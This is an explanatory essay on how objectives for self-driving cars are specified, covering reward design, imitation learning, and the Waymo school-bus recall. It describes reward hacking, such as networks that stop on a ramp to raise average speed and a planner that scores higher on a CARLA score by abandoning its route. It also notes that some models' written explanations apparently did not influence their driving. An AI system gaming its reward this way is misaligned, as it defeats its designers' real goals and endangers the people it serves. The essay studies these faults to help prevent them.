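If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1%. If it is a million times as bad, as hitting a child surely is, the threshold falls to 0.0001%. Sensors can almost never rule out an obstacle with that much certainty, so the car would brake very often. Designers have to use a smaller ratio than they might defend in public, or limit braking by some other rule, as Uber did before the Tempe crash by delaying braking for one second.

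"Do not hit an object" also doesn't limit what the car may give up to avoid a collision. The car could swerve across a solid line, stop dead on a freeway, or refuse to drive at all. The phrase also leaves out duties that involve nothing to hit. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and again because they entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. A car should stop for a flood or a police officer's raised hand, but an objective that only counts collisions doesn't penalize it for failing to do so.

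### Adding everything into one score

The commonest solution is a weighted sum. The designer lists what matters, gives each item a weight, and adds the results. Planners use such sums to compare paths. Researchers also use them in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The total for one drive is

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

where each R is the reward for one step of the drive, and the program learns to maximize the average of G over many drives.

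Suppose the car earns +1 for every metre it drives and −1,000 for every collision. If it crashes c times per kilometre, its average score per kilometre is

1,000 − 1,000c

A car that crashes once per kilometre scores 0, the same as a parked one. A car that crashes every two kilometres scores 500. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once per kilometre.

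The same weights affect how boldly the car drives. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 1,000 points per crash. In the time a cautious car covers 900 metres without crashing, a bolder one covers 1,000 metres but crashes once every 20 kilometres, which loses it 50 points on average. The cautious car scores 900 and the bolder one 950. By setting these weights, the designer has chosen the bolder car, which nobody would choose for a taxi service.

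American police record about 6 million crashes a year over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or roughly one per 860,000 kilometres. The penalty would have to be about 860 million for the break-even point to match that rate.

A program crashes constantly at the start of training, so with a penalty that high, the quickest way for it to improve its score is to stop moving. It may then never learn that careful driving would score even better. Designers are therefore tempted to keep the penalty low or to add small rewards for good driving habits.

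Weighted sums remain popular because they always produce an answer. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and passing it means crossing a solid centre line. If the penalty is 50 points for crossing and 1 point for each second of waiting, the planner crosses when the other lane is clear and it predicts that the van will stay for more than 50 seconds. An engineer who finds that too impatient can raise the penalty for crossing. But the planner trades off everything else in the sum the same way, including collisions.

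### What researchers found in published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialize in driving. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the whole reward function, usually by writing to the researchers.

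"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight sanity checks to reward functions. Four look for outright faults: risky hints about how to drive, a ranking of drives that people would agree is wrong, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a program could learn to exploit. The other four look for warning signs: an outcome the reward leaves out, an outcome it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem in the paper that presents the reward.

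Thirteen of the 19 papers, and arguably two more, used reward shaping, which means they rewarded habits as well as results. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, steering straight or overtaking. One penalized changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that this penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Shaping can be safe if the designer rewards changes in some measure rather than its level. A car that earns points for every second it spends near the centre of the lane can collect more by driving slowly. If it instead earns points for moving towards the centre and loses the same number for moving away, the gains and losses cancel, and the total depends only on where it starts and finishes. As long as the designer also handles the end of the drive correctly, this kind of shaping doesn't change which way of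 driving is best. Knox and colleagues recommend methods with this guarantee, and advise designers to keep shaping rewards separate from the true reward.

They measured each reward function's tolerance of risk by finding the crash rate at which driving and not driving score the same, as in the example of one crash per kilometre. They then compared these rates with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward function they could test this way, driving would have scored higher than not driving for a car that crashed far more often than drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

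The trained programs didn't necessarily crash that often. A program can drive better than its break-even point requires, and the objective usually favors this, because every crash still lowers its score. The comparison shows that these objectives would have been unfit for deciding whether a car was safe enough to drive. Nobody proposed to use them that way in 2021, and Knox and colleagues, some of whom worked at the car-parts maker Bosch, say they don't mean to condemn the earlier work.

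A designer might still hope that a slightly wrong reward leads to slightly wrong driving. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by giving learning programs a proxy reward and then measuring the true one. They distinguish three kinds of error and illustrate them with road traffic:

- **Misweighting** means that the proxy includes the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. If the true goal is short commutes with little acceleration, to limit emissions, a proxy might count acceleration too lightly.
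- **An ontological error** means that the proxy measures the wrong quantity for the same idea. A designer who wants less congestion might reward high average speed instead of short commutes.
- **A scope error** means that the proxy covers too small an area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

In one simulation, a program controlled cars joining a highway where the other cars drove like humans. When it was trained to maximize average speed as a proxy, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway went faster and far outnumbered the stopped ones.

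A simplified example shows how a car can raise the proxy, average speed, by stopping instead of merging. Suppose 20 cars would average 27 metres per second if the last one merged. If it stops instead, the other 19 can drive at 30, and the average over all 20 rises to 28.5. But over a 3-kilometre trip, everyone's commute is 111 seconds if the car merges. If it stops and takes an hour to finish the trip, the average commute is 275 seconds.

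Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in four settings, including a video game and a simulation of blood-sugar control. Five proxies led to worse results on the true reward. In four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly once the network was large enough, so tests on small networks would have given little warning of the change. In the traffic simulation, more skill was harmful when the proxy gave too little weight to lane changes, but not when it gave too little weight to acceleration.

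### Driving scores and how to game them

Reinforcement learning for driving has grown since those papers, at least in simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a program on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of humans. It averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Poor rewards evidently no longer prevent such programs from learning to drive well. But more practice also gives a program more chances to find any loophole in its reward.

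Some researchers have responded by making rewards simpler. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger and colleagues replaced the usual long sum of terms with a reward based mainly on the share of the route that the car completed. An infraction either reduced that reward by a fixed proportion or ended the drive. The program kept improving when they increased the amount of data in each update, whereas training with a popular, more complicated reward had failed. It also clearly beat earlier programs trained on complicated rewards. This fits the advice of Knox and colleagues to reward outcomes instead of habits.

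A simple score can still have a loophole. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use to compare systems, has a standard driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. The factor for hitting another vehicle is 0.6. Suppose a planner hits four vehicles, evenly spaced along a route. If it finishes the route, it scores 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If it parks halfway, it has hit only two, and it scores

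0.5 × 0.6² = 18%

So the planner scores higher by abandoning the route, even though it drives just as badly and strands its passenger. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin et al., 2024) describes this flaw and proposes a change to the score.

Ending the drive after a crash has a similar weakness if it is the only penalty. The car loses all its potential reward if it crashes at the start of the route, but only the last 5% if it crashes 95% of the way along, even though people near the destination deserve as much care as people near the start.

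### Minimum safe distances

A designer can avoid putting a price on some things by forbidding them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), does this with minimum distances. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

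or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols are:

- vᵣ and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least deceleration with which the rear car will then brake
- B, the greatest deceleration with which the front car might brake

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops. The last term gives the distance the front car covers, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

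If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 = 68.2 metres and the front car covers 25, so the minimum gap is about 43 metres. If the rear car must brake at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to about 18 metres.

An advantage of such a rule is that the car may not accept a smaller gap, however much time that would save. Anyone can check from a log whether the car kept its distance. If the assumptions hold and every driver obeys the rules, nobody runs into the car in front. RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a collision, so a car that is hit from behind while standing at a red light has not broken its rules.

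But the choice of b and ρ matters as much as the choice of weights in a weighted sum, because it sets the compromise between safety and progress. At 20 metres per second, 43 metres is a gap of more than two seconds, and in heavy traffic other drivers will keep moving into it. A gap of 18 metres is less than a second, and it relies on brakes and a road surface good enough for hard braking.

A minimum-distance rule depends on how the software predicts other road users will move. Uber's car could not have kept a safe distance from Elaine Herzberg when its software predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. If another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the rear car is already too close, whatever it does next. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires the rear car to brake until the gap is safe again. In more complicated situations, where every path breaks some limit, the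 objective must specify which limit the planner should break.

### Rewards learned from people

Instead of choosing weights, engineers can try to infer them from human behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, they look for a reward that would make recorded human driving come out as the best choice. They can also show people pairs of drives and ask which is better. A common model for such comparisons is

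P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

where G_A and G_B are the total rewards of the two drives. If drive A scores 2 points more than drive B, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until its predictions match people's answers.

This is attractive for matters of judgement, because most people can tell whether a car passed a delivery van politely, though few could say how many points politeness is worth. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gave a similar reason for moving away from hand-written code.

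Learning a reward from people works less well for collisions. Ordinary driving records contain very few of them, so the data give little evidence of whether drivers regard a crash as a thousand or a billion times worse than a delay. People comparing videos may not notice that one car came within half a second of hitting a cyclist. Human drivers also speed and roll through stop signs, and a reward inferred from their behaviour will count these habits as good driving unless somebody corrects it. A learned reward is also harder to inspect than a list of weights, especially when it is a neural network.

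### Rules in order of priority

Designers can avoid exchange rates by ranking the rules. The planner first compares paths by how badly they break the most important rule. It moves to the next rule only if the paths tie. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for self-driving cars and also allows designers to leave some pairs of rules unranked.

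In the delivery van example, the order of priorities might be to avoid harming people, then to obey lane markings, then to make progress. A regulator or a passenger can easily read that order and argue about it. It also makes the car wait behind the van until the van moves, however long that takes. A designer can add an exception for blocked lanes, but then has to define when a lane counts as blocked.

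Strict ranking also handles small risks badly. Driving always carries some chance of hurting somebody, and staying parked carries less, so if avoiding harm always outranks progress, the car should never set out. In practice, the designer has to treat risks below some level as zero. Choosing that level still means deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of progress, but the designer makes that decision only once and explicitly.

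Most real systems probably need to combine these methods. A ranking is best for duties that convenience should never override, and minimum distances suit hazards the software can measure. The software can then use weights or learned preferences to choose among the remaining paths. But combining methods creates more ways for two requirements to interact that nobody planned for, as happened when Waymo's cars encountered school buses.

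### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the sign folds away, because children may be about to cross. A car can break this rule without coming near anyone.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped school bus. The car passed close to students getting off on one side of the bus, then passed the extended stop arm on the other. The agency thought similar incidents had highly likely happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

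Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles, explains the cause of the recall. Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This was a reasonable goal, and for a long time it caused no known trouble with stopped school buses. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

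Waymo doesn't say how the predictions changed. The software may have become more likely to predict that a stopped bus was about to leave. Suppose it classifies the car as an obstruction when it estimates that a bus has more than a 20% chance of pulling out. If the old version put the chance at 5% and the new version puts it at 30%, the car now starts to move, even though the rule about priority vehicles hasn't changed.

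The flaw in the objective therefore predated the incidents. Waymo's software let the goal of not impeding a bus override the requirement to stay stopped for it, but this hardly mattered while the predictions seldom brought the two into conflict. Engineers who reviewed only the August changes would have seen prediction code, which might even have been more accurate than the code it replaced.

Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it, which Waymo later judged to be the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release to fix it. Waymo installed the fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fix stopped the software from prioritising not impeding other vehicles over staying stopped for a school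 bus, and made other changes to how the cars behave around buses.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. The citations were all between 25 September and 14 November. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, though the cars encountered no school bus on most of those miles.

The incidents continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Topka (2025) noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, that the district had documented 19 incidents and had asked the company to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation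 News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that an empty Waymo car facing a bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

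Reordering the rules could not have prevented that. "Stay stopped for a school bus with active signals" works only if the system correctly identifies whether the signals are active, and here it accepted a wrong answer from a person. A more cautious rule might have kept the car waiting whenever its own sensors still showed flashing lights, whatever the agent said. The car would then sometimes wait needlessly behind buses whose signals the software had misread.

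Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. A reward learned from those drivers would have treated passing as normal. Waymo also compared its cars with human drivers. It told Axios that the November update had made its cars better than humans in these situations, and before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often humans illegally pass school buses. Waymo's cars could be better than human drivers and still pass a bus occasionally, but the Austin schools wanted them never to do it. A software update cannot settle which of these specifications is right.

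On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so we can't tell whether incidents became rarer. The repair may have failed, or it may have helped while the remaining incidents accumulated over a whole year.

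Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company promised to answer the agency's questions. About eight months without a citation is a marked change from 12 in seven weeks, although those months include the summer holidays and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation and issues one. If the later incidents resemble the one on 12 January, Waymo may have repaired the fault it described in its recall, but its cars could still pass school buses for other reasons.

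## Training on recorded human driving

Engineers can train a network to imitate recorded human driving instead of setting a penalty for every delay and collision by hand. Most published end-to-end planners use this method, called imitation learning. But a network that closely matches the recordings can still drive badly.

### What the network minimises

A trainer starts with N recorded moments. Each one pairs an observation o, such as camera images and the car's speed, with the driver's action a, such as a steering angle or the path over the next three seconds. If π(o) is the network's output for an observation, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, write the usual objective as

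L(π) = (1/N) × [ℓ(π(o₁), a₁) + … + ℓ(π(o_N), a_N)]

where ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the driver's action. Training adjusts the network to make this average as small as possible.

The choice of loss function ℓ is part of the specification. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a lane, and half the recorded drivers pass it 1 metre to the left while the other half pass it 1 metre to the right. If ℓ is the squared distance from the recorded path, a network that always goes left has an average loss of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A network that drives straight into the box has a lower average loss of 1, so training favours it. Many newer planners avoid this by producing several candidate paths with a probability for each.

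An average also gives every moment the same weight. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalVAD* that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, show straight driving. They tested a published planner, VAD-tiny, and found an average path error of 0.75 metres when the car was going straight and 1.07 metres when it was turning. A child running into the road might fill 20 moments out of several million, so errors in those moments would barely change the average.

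### How small errors grow

The objective only covers situations that the human drivers got into. Once the network is driving, its own actions determine what it observes next. If it steers a little too far right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the recorded drivers usually were. The recordings contain fewer examples of driving there, so the network's next action is more likely to be wrong, and that error takes the car further from the situations in the recordings.

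Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has T steps, and the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations that the human driver would reach. Each mistake costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

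ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T. The bound in Ross and Bagnell's paper is a little looser and allows an added cost of up to T²ε.

A ten-second drive at ten steps per second has T = 100. If ε = 0.001, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes, and the sum above gives about 5. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive doubles Tε but quadruples the bound.

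Some problems do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but afterwards it has to rely on its own predictions. With the same T and ε, their formula gives 4.7 mistakes. Ordinary lane-keeping is more forgiving because human drivers also drift by a few centimetres, and the recordings show them correcting it.

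### Collecting corrections where the network goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". First, a person drives and the trainer fits a network to the recordings. Then the network drives, and the person labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The trainer adds these labelled situations to the original data, fits a new network to all of it, and repeats. In early rounds the person can also take control part of the time, so that less labelling is wasted on situations that a poor network reaches but a better one never would.

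With enough rounds, the added cost falls to about uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. A good driver can correct a 20-centimetre drift within the lane almost at once, so u might be 2, and the bound for the example above is 0.2 mistakes instead of 10. But if the car pulls out in front of a truck, even an expert may be unable to prevent a crash. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

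The two calculations also define ε slightly differently. In DAgger, ε is the error rate over all the situations that the successive networks reached. Those are often harder than the situations in the original recordings, so ε will probably be larger.

DAgger is awkward to use on a real road because people find it hard to say exactly how they would steer when they aren't steering, and because a flawed network has to drive the car. In later versions, a supervisor takes over when the network is about to make a mistake, and the trainer keeps only those corrections. This is safer, but it yields no labels for mistakes the supervisor fails to notice.

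### Is the quadratic penalty too pessimistic?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the penalty can be much milder. They assume that the cost of a whole drive can't exceed some amount R, however long the drive is. They also assume that training penalises the network according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the driver's action. If the driver always does the same thing in the same situation, the added cost is then at most roughly

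R × log(M)/n

where n is the number of recorded drives and M is the number of different policies the network could learn. T doesn't appear. A longer drive offers more chances to go wrong, but each recording of a longer drive also contains more steps to learn from. With R = 1, a million possible policies and 10,000 recorded drives, the added cost is about 0.0014. A real neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies, so it would need more data.

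This reasoning works well for choices that a network can copy exactly, such as stopping or going, but a network can only approximate a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that small errors in continuous actions such as steering can grow exponentially with the length of the drive. This can happen even when the vehicle naturally damps small disturbances and the expert drives smoothly, because the network's reactions to its own deviations may enlarge them. A deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

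Their proof covers networks that choose one smooth, predictable action at a time. It doesn't cover the many current planners that commit to several actions at once, choose randomly among different manoeuvres, or do both. It also doesn't apply if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A trainer who wants a network to recover from drifting therefore needs recordings in which cars drift and recover, rather than more hours of perfectly centred driving.

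### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

A network can also copy recorded driving accurately while mistaking what caused the driver's actions, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera's view includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the road.

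Training favours this rule because it can make very few errors on recorded frames. Suppose that in every 300 frames the driver brakes once, for 30 frames, and the dashboard light lags the pedal by one frame. "Brake when the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of braking and in the first frame after it, which is 2 frames in 300, or 0.7%. A network that looks for red lights and pedestrians but misjudges 1% of frames scores worse. On the road, though, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so a car that waits for the light will never start braking.

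The dashboard is only an illustration. De Haan and colleagues experimented on simpler tasks, including Atari games in which they displayed the player's previous action on the screen. Networks given this information still predicted recorded actions well, but they played much worse. To fix this, the researchers trained a network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs, then found which inputs it should ignore by letting it play or by asking an expert. Both methods use information that the recordings don't contain.

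A car's own speed can have the same effect as the dashboard light. Codevilla and colleagues described this "inertia problem" in 2019. A car waiting 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 frames in which the driver stays put and one in which the driver sets off. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right for 99.7% of these frames, but a car that follows it may never move again. A related shortcut is to repeat the car's previous action, which nearly always matches the recording because drivers rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next.

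More data of the same kind may not help. If human drivers always brake in time, the light is always on while they are braking, and a million more hours of their driving will contain the same pattern. DAgger can help because it creates the missing cases, in which the network fails to brake, the light stays off, and the expert labels the frame "brake". These cases contradict the shortcut of braking only when the light is on.

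A similar problem in robotics shows that a shortcut can persist no matter how much data there is. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, wanted a small network to learn the corrections that a human operator made to a large network controlling a robot arm. If the small network receives the large one's action as an input, it can cancel that action and must then learn the whole task alone. They prove that this is an exact solution of the training problem, so more data can't remove it. They fixed the problem by withholding the input. With two hours of human corrections, the arm's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10% to 53%.

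### Two early responses from Waymo

Waymo's researchers faced both problems in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). They found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for plain imitation. One cause was the car's record of its own recent motion. The network could learn to treat slowing down in that record as the cue to stop at a stop sign, so it would never stop when it drove by itself. The researchers removed the past motion from half of the training examples so that the network had to use other cues.

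To teach recovery, the researchers took recorded paths, shifted a point in the middle by up to half a metre and turned the car's heading. They then fitted a smooth curve through the shifted point and back to the end of the original path. This gave the network examples of a car drifting and returning, although nobody had driven them. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and copying those would be dangerous, so the researchers added penalties for both and ignored the imitation score in a random share of the examples. The penalties brought back some of the hand-written objective that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

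*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving by people and simple rewards for safety. The researchers sorted test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38%. We would expect this pattern if errors compound mainly where recordings are scarce.

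### New ways to remove shortcuts

Recent methods try to remove shortcuts more systematically. Tang and colleagues' CausalVAD uses a formula from statistics called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) × P(z), summed over every context z

Here Y is the action and S is something in the scene. The left-hand side is the probability of the action if someone deliberately put S there, rather than found it there.

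Suppose 20% of recorded frames show a junction. Drivers brake in 50% of frames at junctions and in 5% elsewhere, and shopfronts make no difference to them. But shopfronts appear in 80% of the junction frames and only 10% of the others. In the raw data, drivers brake in 35% of frames with shopfronts and in 7% of frames without, so a network may learn to brake for shops. The formula weights the two contexts by how common they are overall, with or without shopfronts:

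0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

The answer is the same with and without shopfronts, so the false connection disappears.

This calculation requires knowing that junctions link shopfronts to braking. CausalVAD has no list of such contexts. It sorts an existing planner's internal descriptions of objects, road features and moving vehicles into 19 clusters, treats the clusters as contexts, and removes from the planner's input whatever they can predict. The clusters are not guaranteed to match the real sources of confusion.

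On recorded driving, CausalVAD reduced the average path error from 0.74 to 0.54 metres compared with VAD-tiny, and the rate of predicted collisions from 0.44% to 0.11%. In turns, the path error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. The gain was much smaller in Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next. CausalVAD succeeded on only 19% of routes there, up from 14% for VAD-tiny.

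Tang and colleagues also tested how much each planner relied on the car's speed by setting its speed input to zero. VAD-tiny's error rose to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's to 4.80, which they interpret as a sign that CausalVAD relies less on speed as a shortcut. But both errors grew about ninefold, and even a good planner needs to know the car's speed, so a false value should change its path. The stronger evidence is that an absurd reading of 100 metres per second raised VAD-tiny's error to 18.3 metres but CausalVAD's to only 6.0.

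Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the recordings. Drivers drift from the lane centre for reasons no camera captures, such as habit or brief inattention, and a network may learn false causes for this. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their planner to follow the lane centres it detected and to avoid the predicted positions of other vehicles. They used the recorded path to choose the target lane, and as a substitute where no lane centre was nearby.

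In Bench2Drive, the full method raised the success rate to 49%, compared with 15% for the original planner. A version trained with no reward for matching the recorded path strayed from it by 2.89 metres on average, compared with 0.87 metres for a version trained by pure imitation. Yet it succeeded in 33% of merging and overtaking tests, compared with 15% for the pure imitator. The full method drove less comfortably than the original planner, with a comfort score of 12 compared with 46. It also depends on accurate detection, because errors in locating the lane centre make the training signal wrong.

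Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead used an eye tracker to record where people looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving. They then added a term to the objective that rewarded the network for responding to the same parts of the image. In the driving tests, the method's improvement over plain imitation was 76% larger than that of competing methods. The method assumes that people look at what matters and ignore what doesn't, which the researchers admit isn't always true. It also can't use the enormous archives of driving recorded without gaze data.

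### Auditing a planner without retraining it

Before paying to train a new planner, a company may want to check whether its existing one uses shortcuts. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that deletes one detected object at a time from the planner's input and measures how much the planned path changes. The method then estimates from the object's position, speed and type whether it could physically affect the car. An object is a suspected shortcut if it has a large influence on the path but no plausible way of affecting the car.

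The test used 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two deliberate faults. The planner braked for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The audit found 89% of the cases in which the planner relied on one of these objects, and 95% of its flags were correct. When the audit considered only an object's influence on the path, that second figure fell to 34%, because the planner also reacted strongly to real hazards.

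The researchers then audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, an object that could affect the car influenced the planned path 9.5 times as much as one that couldn't. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path about as much as the average relevant one. This comparison makes the planner look worse than it probably is. Each frame contained about 40 irrelevant objects and, on average, fewer than one that was clearly relevant, and with 40 objects the highest influence will often be high by chance.

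When Guo, Chen and colleagues hid the suspicious objects, the average path error rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They argue that a comparison with recordings can't show whether a planner has stopped using shortcuts, and Huang's results support that argument. But the error may also have risen because some of the hidden objects were useful, such as a pedestrian on the pavement whom the physical rule wrongly excluded. A test in which the car drives would help settle this, but they haven't run one yet. The audit also can't find shortcuts based on the car's speed or the background, since it only deletes detected objects.

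### Does a correct explanation predict a correct path?

Some newer planners, called vision-language-action models, generate a written explanation of their reasoning before choosing a path. If the explanation is that the car is slowing for a cyclist, an engineer may take this as evidence that the model isn't relying on a shortcut.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models understand what affects the car. In the paper's example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk and another car parked at the side. The car keeps going because of the light. The pedestrian doesn't affect it yet but would if she stepped out, and the parked car doesn't matter. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about such differences, based on 850 nuScenes scenes, and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as one in which the light has turned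 red.

The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best model, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. Four of the driving models scored below 40%. Training for driving seems to explain some of the poor performance, since driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models built on the same language model. Part of that gap may come from the format of the answers, because the researchers counted any answer they couldn't read as wrong.

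Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to plan more accurate paths. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the path error was −0.1, whereas a strong link would give a figure close to −1. UniDrive-VLA, which planned the most accurate paths, ranked seventh on the questions. Its average error was 0.68 metres in the original scenes but 2.90 metres when the researchers asked it to plan for an altered scene.

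With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. The comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show whether a given model drives better in the scenes it explains correctly. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with text that called for different behaviour. The path planned by one model, Alpamayo-1.5, did not change, and another's did not change as long as it could see the road. These results suggest that the text did not influence the driving, but the researchers tested only one scene.

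*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) examines the effect of having a model reason before it chooses an action. Oh and Lee trained two versions of each of five small vision-language models on videos of accidents. One version had to explain how the accident could have been avoided and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going, while the other only had to choose.

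The explanations mostly made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose to stop in 46% of the cases that required it, up from 22%, but correctly chose to keep going in only 45% of cases, down from 59%. In videos of normal driving with no accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the version without explanations. The extra caution persisted after further training with rewards.

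Oh and Lee then hid parts of the videos. If the models had understood the accidents, hiding the cause of an accident should have changed their decisions more than hiding something irrelevant. People who took the same test showed this difference. Qwen with explanations changed its decision 52% of the time when they hid the cause, 55% when they hid an irrelevant object, and 52% when they hid a random patch of background. Its decisions seem to have been unstable under any change to the picture.

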